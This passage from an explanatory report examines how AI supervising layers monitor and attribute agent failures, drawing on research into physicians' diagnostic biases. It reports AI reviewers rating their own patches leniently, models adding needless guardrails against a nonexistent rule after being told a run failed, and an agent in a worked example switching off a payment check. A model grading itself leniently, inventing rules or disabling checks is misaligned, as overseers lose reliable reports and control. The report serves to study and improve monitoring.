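Chae and colleagues found no overall favouritism when the sets of ingredients were unlabelled. Their analysis accounted for the quality of each set and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores. The ingredients came from a fixed list, so the models had no writing of their own to recognise.

### Testing a reviewer on prepared examples

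Developers often test a reviewer by inserting patches into the conversation as if the reviewer had written them, then checking how well it rates them. This test can miss the leniency, because the effect is strongest when the reviewer really did write the patches. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.99 on GPT-5's patches even when they were presented as Claude's own, whereas GPT-5 scored only 0.89 and 0.92 on the same patches. Khullar and colleagues suspect that models recognise their own work, but they haven't identified how.

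The developer may then choose the wrong threshold for approval. Suppose broken patches never score above 5 out of 10 in the test, so the developer approves anything that scores 6 or more. If the reviewer scores its own broken patches two points higher once deployed, those that would have scored 4 or 5 will pass.

Tests that use prepared examples can make models seem too harsh on their own work rather than too lenient. When Khullar and colleagues presented prepared essays as the model's own work, seven of the ten models they ranked judged the essays more harmful than in the baseline. A better test would have the model review work it has just produced, in the same format as in real use.

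The problem can still appear when mistakes are inserted, however. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) reports that this blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. The models were evidently able to correct many of the errors they had left uncorrected.

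### Should the supervising layer share a conversation?

The supervising layer needs a record of what the agent did, but it doesn't need to continue the agent's conversation. Developers can copy the trace into a new context and present it as material to examine. Asking the agent a follow-up question is simpler and can use less computation, because the model can reuse earlier results, but Khullar and colleagues warn that it is likely to make monitoring worse. In the payment case, asking the agent whether its configuration edit was safe would be a weak check.

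The evidence that a new conversation helps a model find more errors is less clear. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, then had the same model review them. The score, F1, combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct:

| Review | F1 |
|---|---|
| New session, work only | 28.6% |
| New session, work and original request | 23.8% |
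| Same session, one review | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.7% |

Reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the same session, but its lead over a single review was small enough to be due to chance. That lead would have been statistically significant if Song had not excluded one run whose records looked unreliable. The test may also understate the benefit, because the errors were planted and a model would probably defend them less than its own.

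A separate reviewer can still be too lenient. In a 2026 engineering post about building software with agents, Anthropic reports that agents tend to praise their own work and that a separate evaluator was much easier to make sceptical. But at first the evaluator found real problems, dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. Its grading became reasonable only after several rounds of comparing its judgments with an engineer's and rewriting its instructions.

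### Should it share a model?

Using a different model also avoids leniency towards one's own work, but that model can still be overconfident, as Gemini's 91% estimate for GPT's patches shows. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had other models review the same 30 pieces of work. GPT-5.4's score did not differ significantly from that of Claude in a new session, and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude.

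One review by Claude in a new session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by Claude. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability as a reviewer rather than from using two different models.

A separate conversation is therefore the safer default, and it takes little extra effort. Adding a different model is worthwhile when a missed fault would have serious consequences, although separate reviewers can still make the same errors.

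## Explaining a failure when the outcome is known

Hindsight bias means seeing an outcome as more foreseeable after learning what it was. Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker could have known at the time. Suppose a supervising layer correctly estimates a 1% chance of a fault in the payment case and skips the $100 check, which is worth only $80 at that probability. There is a fault, and the company loses $10,000. A reviewer who says the risk was obviously far above 1% shows hindsight bias. A reviewer who accepts the 1% estimate but still calls the decision a mistake shows outcome bias.

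A bad result can also be fair evidence against a decision. Suppose the reviewer starts out 90% sure that the layer's estimate was right, and thinks that the true risk was 30% if it was wrong. After a fault, the probability that the estimate was right is:

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30) = 0.23

This reviewer has good reason to doubt the layer. Researchers can avoid this problem by randomly assigning different endings to the same case, so that the ending carries no information about the decision. But the participants don't know the endings are random, so part of their reaction may still be reasonable.

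### Naming biases after the fact

Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight ambiguous cases and pick out the cognitive biases in each from a list. The ending implied a correct diagnosis in half the cases and an error in the other half. They recruited the physicians from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, so the participants probably knew more about such biases than most physicians.

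The physicians reported an average of 1.75 biases per case when the diagnosis seemed correct and 3.45 when it seemed wrong. They identified individual biases between 73% and 125% more often after an apparent error. They also disagreed about which biases were present, with agreement scores for individual biases ranging from 0.000 to 0.044, which is effectively no agreement. Agreement might have been higher with clearer cases.

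Zwaan and colleagues attribute the doubling to hindsight bias. It is closer to outcome bias as defined above, because the physicians were judging the quality of the reasoning rather than how predictable the result had been. Either way, the doubling is a reason to doubt bias counts from cases that analysts already know went wrong, such as the five or six per case in the cognitive autopsies, and any theory of error that relies on those counts.

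### The same care with different endings

For *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024) had 191 Dutch physicians, most of them in emergency medicine, review four written cases. Each physician saw each case with a good ending, a bad ending or no ending, chosen at random. They rated the care and estimated how likely a bad outcome had been, so the experiment measured both biases. Three of the cases gave these results:

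| Case and intended quality of care | Ending | Physicians who rated the care adequate | Average estimated chance of a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good) | None | 84% | 15% |
| | Good | 88% | 20% |
| | Bad | 44% | 32% |
| Trauma (below average) | None | 31% | 32% |
| | Good | 43% | 32% |
| | Bad | 9% | 44% |
| Chest pain (poor) | None | 8% | 49% |
| | Good | 24% | 38% |
| | Bad | 5% | 62% |

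In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome roughly halved the share of physicians who found the care adequate and doubled physicians' estimate of the risk. In the fourth case, in which a patient with a headache received excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference to either judgment. Plaum and colleagues suggest that excellent care may reduce outcome bias. But the bad outcome in that case was also rare, and one case isn't enough to tell whether the quality of care or the rarity of the outcome explains the result.

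The chest pain case shows the opposite problem. Most physicians disapproved of the care anyway, so a bad outcome could lower their ratings only slightly, but a good outcome tripled the share who found the care adequate. Hospitals are also more likely to review cases that end badly, so poor care that turns out well may go unnoticed. A supervising layer that investigates only failed runs can likewise miss faulty work in runs that succeed.

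Experience as a supervisor doesn't seem to prevent outcome bias. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners scored diagnostic decisions from 1 to 10, with 5 or below counting as insufficient. They gave an average score of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly, although the cases differed only in their final sentence.

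The same biases can affect estimates of how common diagnostic errors are. Zwaan and Singh point out that reviewers who know the correct diagnosis tend to overestimate how likely it looked at the time. The internists in the Swiss hospital study read each record in chronological order, but they had the whole record, so their estimate of 15% may be somewhat too high.

### Which step broke the run?

Failure attribution means finding which agent and which step in a failed trace caused the failure. An AI model doing this is usually told from the start that the run failed. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), for example, tells the model that the run failed and asks for the single critical step. Its prompt does include a guard against hindsight, an instruction to prefer the first step where the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but still went wrong.

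*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a widely used benchmark for this task with 184 labelled failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The benchmark defines a decisive error as a mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. If there are several, it uses the earliest. In the earlier banking example, the decisive error was the missing amount in the cheque deposit. The benchmark scores models on agent-level accuracy (naming the right agent) and step-level accuracy (naming the exact step).

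Three experts labelled the traces, each spending 23 to 31 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion. They also knew that every run had failed, so hindsight could have affected the answer key as well as the models' answers.

The best method in the original experiments found the right step only 14% of the time. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report much better results from newer models:

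| Model | Short traces: right agent | Short traces: right step | Long traces: right agent | Long traces: right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |

The short traces average 9 steps and the long ones 29, so all five models did far better than random guessing. The ranking is less certain, because the percentages are consistent with test sets of just 63 short and 28 long traces. If so, Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by only three of the long traces.

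In *CatchBench*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) got similar results on the short traces with a different prompt. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 45% to 50% of those traces. The researchers cut each step to 1,500 characters, which may have removed some of the evidence.

### What the activations contain

Zheng and colleagues also studied the internal activations of seven small open models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They ran each trace through a model, recorded the activations at the end of every step, and trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to separate the faulty steps from the rest. On a new trace, they took the highest-scoring step as the probe's prediction.

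The probes found the right step in 37% to 48% of short traces, while the models' own answers were right in 11% to 24%, even with the best of three prompting methods for each model. On long traces, the probes were right in 18% to 29% and the answers in 4% to 18%. Zheng and colleagues call this a "knows-but-won't-say" gap.

That name may be too strong. Unlike the prompted models, the probes learned from labelled examples, so a probe may have picked up patterns in the labels that the model had never connected with failure. A second experiment gives the idea more support. The researchers identified parts of each model whose attention tended to fall on the faulty step and connected them to the parts that produced the answer. This beat the best prompting method for all seven models on both sets of traces, although they again used labelled traces to choose which parts to connect. It is unclear whether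 the much larger commercial models have a similar gap.

### What fuller traces change

The traces in Who&When include what each agent wrote but not everything it read. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this missing information makes reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from three agent systems and also records the inputs, prompts and system design.

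A model named the right step in 28% of cases when it received the whole trace at once, compared with 16% when it saw only the agents' outputs. Its accuracy at naming the right agent rose less, from 51% to 62%. Its accuracy at naming the step rose to 30% when it could search the trace with tools, and to 33% when it could also rerun parts of the failed run to test its explanations. The abstract's "up to 76%" improvement from full traces is relative, a rise from about 17% to 30%. These experiments used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current ones would probably score higher. But no model can reliably tell whether an agent ignored an instruction if the trace doesn't show the instruction.

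TraceElephant also defines the faulty step differently from Who&When. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a fact-checking agent lets it through. Who&When would label the invention as the faulty step, because correcting it would have saved the run. TraceElephant would label the failed check, because the run could still have succeeded until then. Developers of a supervising layer need to choose between these definitions before they can say how often the layer is right. To repair the system, they may need to know about both steps.

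### Catching a failure before the end

CatchBench also tests what an auditor can find before and during a run. Before a run, the auditor can see only the agent's configuration, so its task is to judge whether the agent has permissions it doesn't need. The best AI judge did a little better than flagging every permission (an F1 of 0.70 against 0.60).

During a run, a supervising layer has to predict whether the agent will fail. Zhao and colleagues gave detectors the first quarter, half or three quarters of a trace, and set an AUROC of 0.70 as the bar for a useful warning. On coding tasks, a detector that used only the size of the run reached 0.79 after the first quarter, because failed runs tended to be shorter. Adding information about how the steps depended on one another made no measurable difference. The 0.79 is of limited use for live monitoring because each excerpt was a fixed fraction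 of the finished run. Its length therefore revealed the run's total length, which a supervising layer can't know in advance.

On tau-bench, where agents use tools to help simulated customers, no detector reached 0.70 at any stage, even with the complete trace. This fits Kaddour and colleagues' finding that agents' confidence fell by similar amounts in successful and failed runs. A layer that waits for the outcome will have more evidence, but hindsight may bias its explanations.

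### Is hindsight to blame?

Models often identify the wrong step as the cause of a failure, but none of these experiments shows that they do so because they were given the outcome. The errors could also come from missing inputs or, as AgentTether's designers pointed out, from a later consequence being more visible than the mistake that caused it. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this second problem downstream contamination. In one of its examples, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and spends the following steps trying to recover from an irrelevant page.

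Their method, SOAP, treats warning signs in a later step as evidence against the earlier steps that step draws on. Using the activations of a 9-billion-parameter model, it found the faulty step in 48% of short Who&When traces and 34% of long ones. Zheng and colleagues got similar accuracy from Claude Opus 5's answers, though the two teams tested on different samples.

Hindsight should tend to push blame too early, because it can make a reasonable early choice look like an obvious mistake, while contamination should tend to push it too late. In one of TraceElephant's three systems, models found 8% of the faulty steps in the first third of the run and 52% of those in the last third. This fits contamination better, although early mistakes may leave less evidence. In the other two systems, accuracy was about the same throughout the run.

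Knowing more about the outcome can also help. On TraceElephant, giving the model the correct answer to the agent's task raised step-level accuracy from 26% to 30%. But the model was analysing failed runs in both conditions, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of learning that a run failed.

Another comparison comes closer to testing hindsight. Some methods show the model a trace one step at a time and stop when it reports a mistake, so it judges each step without seeing what followed. If seeing the rest of the trace did serious harm, this should work better than showing everything at once. Chen and colleagues note that the step-by-step approach found the right step more often on Who&When, but it did worse on TraceElephant (17% against 28%). The methods also differ in how much text the model has to handle and when it stops, so neither result isolates the effect of hindsight.

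There is better evidence that outcomes influence AI models in related tasks. In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave five models records of a simple board game in which every move was legal, and asked them to choose fixes. When the instructions described the games as failing, the models added protection against breaking a nonexistent rule in 15 of 60 runs, citing harmless patterns such as repeated moves. With neutral instructions, they did so in none of 60. One model, GLM-5.1, accounted for 11 of the 15, so the problem may not be widespread. But a supervising layer that receives a false alarm would also be looking for the cause of a failure that never happened.

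*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested outcome bias more directly. Eleven models worked on 256 invented tasks, each with two tools, one with a clearly better record. In a scripted run, the agent chose the better tool and it failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson from this run. A new session of the same model read the lesson, the previous result and the tools' full record before choosing a tool. The new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it read an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. After reading the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

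Some of these switches may have been sensible, because if failures might be connected, a recent one could mean that the tool is still broken. The effect was about 18 percentage points when the record had no information on whether failures were independent, and 4 points when they were recorded as independent.

The instructions for writing lessons also depended on the outcome, and those for failures asked for recovery procedures. When the models received the same instructions after either outcome, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, the rate fell from 11.6% to 3.1%. Adding a note to the original instructions, telling the models to judge the decision by what the agent knew beforehand, reduced it only to 7.5%. Nakayashiki also cites a replication of a study on legal responsibility in which LLMs showed much larger hindsight effects than people did. Hindsight could plausibly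 affect failure attribution too, but nobody has yet isolated that effect.

### A test that would tell

A direct test would have models judge the same trace with and without its outcome. It needs traces whose faulty step researchers know in advance. *ReCast* (2026) describes one such collection, Who&When Pro, whose makers planted errors in successful runs and kept the 12,326 traces in which the error caused the run to fail. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) offers another 275 traces and includes matching runs without faults, which would show how often a model reports a fault where there is none. However, planting errors can leave detectable signs of editing, and the CatchBench researchers gave no weight to one of their own sets of planted faults because a simple rule could find those signs.

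The researchers would cut each trace just after the step in question, since later steps often reveal the outcome. They would then choose at random, as Plaum and colleagues did, whether to tell the model that the run failed, that it succeeded, or nothing about the outcome. The tasks should be invented, because *HindsightBench* (2026) warns that models can use what they learned in training about how real events turned out.

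The wording of the question matters too. Suppose a step has a 10% chance of containing a mistake, and the run fails 80% of the time with the mistake and 20% of the time without it. Learning that the run failed should raise the chance of a mistake to 31%, so a model that raises its estimate isn't necessarily biased. The researchers should instead ask how likely failure was given only the information the agent had at that step, and whether the step was reasonable given that information. The correct answers to these questions don't depend on how the run ended. If being told about a failure raises the model's estimate of the risk, that is hindsight bias, and if it lowers the model's rating of the step, that is outcome bias.

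Finally, the model would be given the whole trace, with or without the final result, and asked to name the faulty step. If knowing the result makes it judge sound steps more harshly but doesn't make it worse at finding the planted error, hindsight biases its judgments but doesn't explain the poor attribution scores.

A supervising layer can protect its own records before this test is done. If it has recorded the 0.43 it gave the switched-off check, a reviewer who learns that the agent did switch the check off can still see that the edit hadn't settled the question.

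## What causes the errors, and whether AI supervisors share the causes

LLMs make many errors that look like physicians' errors. In OncoRounds, for instance, they often kept a wrong first diagnosis. But errors that look alike can have different causes, and a remedy for one cause may not work for another. Sleep helps a tired physician, for example, but not a model that has lost track of a finding in a long trace.

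The argument that supervising layers will share physicians' errors goes like this:

1. Diagnostic errors come from recurrent faults of reasoning.
2. Those faults arise from the task of diagnosis itself, or from habits that models learn from human text and training.
3. A supervising layer performs the same task.
4. So a supervising layer will tend to share the faults.

Researchers don't agree that faulty reasoning is the main cause of error even in physicians.

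### Faulty reasoning or missing knowledge

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) analysed 100 diagnostic errors involving internists. Ninety had injured the patient, 33 of them fatally. Cognitive factors contributed to 74% of the errors and system factors, such as poor communication, to 65%. Many errors therefore had both. Premature closure was the most common single cause, and inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

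Croskerry and Campbell came to a similar view in *A Cognitive Autopsy Approach Towards Explaining Diagnostic Failure*. In 30 emergency cases, they identified 168 instances of bias but only five knowledge deficits. In one of the five, a physician didn't consider kidney stones in a patient with Crohn's disease because he didn't know that up to half of such patients have them. They conclude that physicians usually have the knowledge they need but fail to apply it.

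Both teams started from cases they knew had gone wrong, and physicians find about twice as many biases when they think a diagnosis was wrong. The two physicians who reviewed the emergency cases also taught this subject, which may have made them more likely to see biases. A fairer method is to start from patients instead of errors. Zwaan, Thijs and colleagues (2012) did this in *Relating Faults in Diagnostic Reasoning With Diagnostic Errors and Patient Harm*, using the records of 247 breathless patients at five Dutch hospitals. Critics of the bias account cite their review as evidence that insufficient knowledge can cause faulty reasoning.

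Pelaccia, Sherbino and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic reasoning and cognitive error in emergency medicine*, argue that missing knowledge is the main explanation for diagnostic errors. Norman, a co-author, also questioned whether the students in Al Essa's experiment were biased. They count as knowledge both textbook facts and what physicians absorb from thousands of patients, which affects whether the right disease comes to mind at all. A physician who can list the signs of a disease but doesn't think of it lacks knowledge in this sense, whereas Croskerry and Campbell would usually call the same lapse a bias. But Croskerry and Campbell counted it as a knowledge deficit when a physician had heard of a condition without ever seeing a case or a photograph of it.

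So part of the dispute is about what to call the same mistake, and counting mistakes can't settle it. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019), which defends the importance of bias against Norman's argument, also acknowledges that reviewers have to guess at physicians' reasoning, because physicians reason quickly, rarely write their reasoning down and may not be aware of it. As a result, estimates vary widely. In the three broadest studies that Saposnik and colleagues reviewed, the frequency of anchoring ranged from 5.9% to 87.8%, and that of availability bias from 7.8% to 75.6%. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, states that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to errors to a comparable degree. That may be right, but the figures are too uncertain to support it firmly.

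### Fast and slow thinking

Much of this debate draws on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic kind (System 1) and a slow, deliberate kind (System 2). An experienced physician who recognises shingles at a glance is using System 1, and one who works through a list of possible causes is using System 2.

Pelaccia and colleagues describe two ways to apply the theory to diagnostic error. In the version popular in emergency medicine, fast thinking causes the biases and slow thinking is supposed to catch them. Pelaccia and colleagues prefer a second version, in which both kinds of thinking depend on the same knowledge, so slowing down won't help a physician who lacks it. They also compare human memory to generative AI, because both retrieve knowledge by association. The comparison is loose, but it suggests how a model could make the same mistakes as a physician without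 having a similar brain.

Staal, Alsma and colleagues (2021), in *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, found that internal medicine residents took longer to reach wrong diagnoses than correct ones. If fast thinking caused most errors, the wrong diagnoses should have taken less time. The 117 residents each diagnosed eight written cases. Correct diagnoses took an average of 115 seconds and wrong ones 129, adjusted for case length. The experiment compared each resident's correct diagnoses with their own wrong ones, so the gap can't come from better diagnosticians working faster.

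It still doesn't show that hurrying is safe, because a hard case can both slow a resident down and lead to a mistake, and nobody told these residents how long to take. Pelaccia and colleagues cite experiments that did vary the time and found that having more of it didn't improve accuracy. In one, physicians saw electrocardiograms and chest X-rays for between 0.175 and 1 second and judged whether they were normal. Their accuracy was about 70% to 83%, and it improved only slightly with longer exposures. But noticing that something is abnormal is easier than explaining it. Residents in an earlier experiment with distracting clues did better when they worked through the evidence methodically, so how physicians use extra time may matter more than how much they have.

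First impressions are also often right. *The effect of prior experience on diagnostic reasoning* (Monteiro, Sherbino and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which clinicians who thought of the correct diagnosis in the first few minutes were right in the end 95% of the time, compared with 20% for those who didn't. Easy cases probably account for some of that difference.

Longer reasoning has had mixed effects in AI models too. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) found that writing out their reasoning helped models avoid the traps in trick questions, although ChatGPT models solved most of the questions even when forced to answer briefly. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that accuracy often rises as reasoning gets longer, then falls. *The Danger of Overthinking* (2025) found that models did worse on software tasks the more they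 overthought, and *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often reach a correct answer long before they stop reasoning.

These results resemble Staal's, and some have the same weakness, since a hard task can cause both long reasoning and a wrong answer. A model also can't stop at its first correct answer, because only someone with the answer key knows which answer that is. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a closer parallel, in which reasoning in words makes both people and AI models perform worse on some tasks, such as recognising faces or learning a concept from examples. None of those tasks is diagnosis, but the parallel suggests that some effects of slow thinking come from the task.

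### Recent cases that mislead

Availability bias is one of the few biases that researchers have tried to produce on purpose in physicians. Mamede, Van Gog and colleagues (2010), in *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy*, first had 36 residents evaluate the diagnoses of six cases. The residents then quickly diagnosed eight new ones, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different causes. The average scores, out of 4, were:

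| | Resembled an earlier case | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| First-year residents | 2.03 | 1.42 |
| Second-year residents | 1.55 | 2.19 |

The second-year residents did worse on cases that resembled one they had seen, as availability bias predicts, and they gave the earlier diagnosis twice as often for those cases. The first-year residents did better on them. With only 18 residents in each year, neither result is very secure.

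Later attempts to produce the bias have had mixed results. It appeared among some of the Brazilian residents in an experiment described below, but Staal and colleagues used a similar method and found no significant effect. Monteiro and colleagues wrote test cases with equal evidence for two diseases, such as pneumonia and pulmonary embolism, and gave them to just over 100 medical students, residents and staff physicians. Participants chose the first disease of the pair 36% of the time whether they had already seen a similar case of that disease or of the other, and 47% of the time when they had seen neither. The bias should have made them choose a disease more often after seeing a similar case of it. Earlier cases did help the students, who named one of the two diseases 73% of the time without a similar earlier case and 84% to 94% of the time with one.

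Mamede and colleagues chose cases that looked alike but had different causes, so remembering the earlier diagnosis could only mislead. In ordinary practice, a recent case can be useful evidence. In the payment case, the supervising layer initially gives broken logging a probability of 0.25. Suppose it then recalls that the logging broke last week. If such faults tend to recur, that might justify doubling the odds, raising the probability to 0.40. A layer that quadruples the odds instead reaches 0.57 and wrongly makes broken logging its leading explanation.

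A physician can't choose to forget last week's patients, but an LLM that starts each case in a new session has no information about recent cases unless its developers supply it. The developers can choose to show it how often each fault has occurred over the past year, which should be less misleading than showing it only the last fault.

### Teaching physicians to tell diseases apart

If recent cases mislead physicians because they lack knowledge, teaching them should help. *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* (Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues, 2020) tested this with 91 second-year residents in Brazil. In a two-hour session, each resident compared either diseases that cause chronic diarrhoea or diseases that cause jaundice, and looked for the findings that distinguish them. A week later, each resident saw a case of either inflammatory bowel disease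 or hepatitis, then diagnosed six new cases. Three resembled inflammatory bowel disease and three resembled hepatitis, but all had other causes.

The residents whom the paper calls "non-immunised" had trained too, but on the group of diseases that didn't match the misleading case. Rearranging the scores (out of 1) to reflect this gives:

| | Trained on that group of diseases | Trained on the other group |
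|---|---|---|
| Cases resembling the misleading one | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Other cases | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Training raised scores by 0.16 on the cases where a recent diagnosis could mislead. The gain on the other cases was 0.05 and could be due to chance. The paper also reports that the misleading case lowered the scores of non-immunised residents by 0.17. That is the difference between their scores on the cases where they could be misled (0.24) and on the other cases (0.41). They had been trained on the other cases, so training may explain some of the difference.

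A second experiment, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* (Mamede, Goeijenbier and colleagues, 2020), measured what 62 Dutch residents already knew. The residents had up to two seconds to decide whether each of 24 findings belonged to a given disease. On four cases that resembled ones they had just seen, the less knowledgeable half gave the earlier diagnosis an average of 0.97 times, and the more knowledgeable half 0.35 times. Both halves took about 79 seconds per case, so the more knowledgeable residents weren't simply being more careful. However, the experiment didn't assign residents their level of knowledge, so the two halves may have differed in other ways.

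Together, the experiments suggest that bias and missing knowledge are often parts of the same error. For example, a recent case brings the wrong disease to mind, and the physician accepts it because they don't know which finding rules it out. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* mentions a similar link, that a lack of diagnostic skill may underlie premature closure. The argument about AI supervisors requires that faults of reasoning recur, and they do, but how often a diagnostician commits them depends partly on what the diagnostician knows. An LLM that knows a lot about software in general may still commit them often if it knows very little about the payment system it is watching.

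### Where models get their habits

Some faults could arise in any system that diagnoses. Meta-AQUA, the story-reading program from the 1990s, was not trained on large amounts of human text, yet it accepted the first explanation that survived its checks. Its designers chose this behavior, but like physicians, they faced the problem that comparing every possible explanation takes time.

Other habits could come from training. LLMs first learn to predict text (pretraining), and developers then often fine-tune them on examples of requests and good answers. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to find out which stage shapes a model's biases. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on each of two sets of examples and scored the resulting models on 32 biases. To test for anchoring, for instance, they asked a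 model how much of a resource to allocate, with or without first asking whether it intended to allocate more than 74%.

Versions of the same pretrained model had more similar biases than models that shared only their fine-tuning examples. On a measure of how well a grouping separates the models, where 0 means not at all and 1 means perfectly, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by fine-tuning examples scored 0.028. Both scores are low, but the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining.

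That doesn't show that models copy them from human writing. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, which could explain some of the differences between them. Fine-tuning also had large effects. On one measure of belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable), both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning. Afterwards, T5 scored 0.50 and OLMo −0.32, the opposite direction from people. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning examples, most versions kept the direction of their original model.

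These models were small by current standards, so the numbers may not carry over to the models developers would use as supervisors. The experiment does make it plausible that models acquire lasting biases in training. A list of physicians' errors is a reasonable place to start testing a supervising layer, but it is incomplete because some of the models' biases may be unlike human ones.

### Fatigue and interruptions

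Unlike physicians, AI models don't get tired. Croskerry and Campbell found 28 instances of conditions that make errors more likely. Fatigue was the most common, with seven instances, followed by sleep deprivation, with four. They suspect that they missed others, because such conditions are so normal in emergency departments that staff no longer notice them. Fatigue may also make physicians rely more on mental shortcuts, so some of the biases in these cases could be effects of tiredness that an AI supervisor would not inherit.

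Interruptions may matter less than people assume. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments that did not detect the expected harm.

Fatigue is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because physicians also distort evidence and follow misleading suggestions in short experiments. Croskerry and Campbell's cases also included errors after handovers and under time pressure, and both conditions have close equivalents in software. A supervising layer may receive a poor summary from another agent, or have a limit on how many tool calls it can make.

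### Causes particular to models

A model can lose track of evidence in a long context. This may be why the agent that traced faults in an online shop sometimes gave the wrong answer even after seeing evidence of the true cause, though the experiment didn't establish that context length was the problem.

Limited working memory restricts how much physicians can analyse at once, and they overlook findings in long records, as AI supervisors do. The errors can look the same, but the remedies differ. A developer can have an AI supervisor copy each important finding into a short list and reread the list before it answers. That should help if the supervisor has lost track of a finding, but not if it read the finding and misjudged it.

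Training may also teach models to answer when they should abstain. Suppose a training exercise gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*k* for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns an average of *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) points, so it should answer only when:

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, *k* is 0 and the model should always guess. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model trained without a penalty would make a poor supervisor in a setting where the 3-point penalty applies.

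This could explain why models answered about 70% of the medical questions from which researchers had removed the correct option. But that test measured only the behaviour, not whether training caused it. The cause may not be unique to models, since medical students also take exams that reward guessing. Other faults seem to have no counterpart in medicine. For example, models in the tests by Riddell and colleagues treated hallucinated tool results as real.

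Models would make errors of this kind in addition to the ones they share with physicians, so it is risky to borrow only medicine's safeguards. A checklist of human biases, for example, would not include a step for confirming that a tool call took place.

### No settled catalogue of agent faults

Supervising an agent can be easier than diagnosing a patient in some ways and harder in others. A supervising layer can often rerun last night's payments under different settings, which a physician can't do with a patient's illness. The layer may also have a fuller record of what happened. But the agent it watches may have changed that record, or may have written the explanation the layer is checking.

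The most important difference may be that medicine has a long list of named diseases with known findings. The training in Brazil depended on this, because four expert internists first agreed on which findings pointed to each disease, and the residents then compared their answers with that list. Agent faults have no such settled catalogue. Two benchmarks for failure attribution, Who&When and TraceElephant, even define the faulty step differently.

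If missing knowledge explains many of physicians' errors, an AI supervisor could be worse off than a physician, because nobody has yet worked out much of what it would need to know. Developers can start with faults they have confirmed in their own system and record how to tell each one from similar faults. For example, a switched-off check and broken logging both bring the error count to zero. Developers could tell them apart by submitting deliberately wrong payments with the check on and seeing whether they appear in the error record.

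## Structured reflection on the evidence for and against each explanation

Structured reflection means checking a diagnosis by listing, for each candidate explanation, the findings for it, the findings against it and the expected findings that are missing. Silvia Mamede and colleagues developed the procedure for physicians and call it deliberate reflection. Kuhn, Mamede and colleagues (2022), in *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, describe these steps:

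1. Read the case and name the most likely diagnosis.
2. Go back to the case and list the findings that support this diagnosis.
3. List the findings that count against it.
4. List the findings you would expect if it were right but that are absent.
5. Name an alternative diagnosis and repeat steps 2 to 4, then do the same for a third.
6. Rank the diagnoses by likelihood and choose one.

### The payment case as a table

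In the payment-checking example, the supervising layer's first explanation is a successful fix. Suppose it has found the edited configuration, and has now also read the deployment records and the rest of the log. With some invented findings added, its table might look like this:

| Explanation | Findings for it | Findings against it | Expected but missing |
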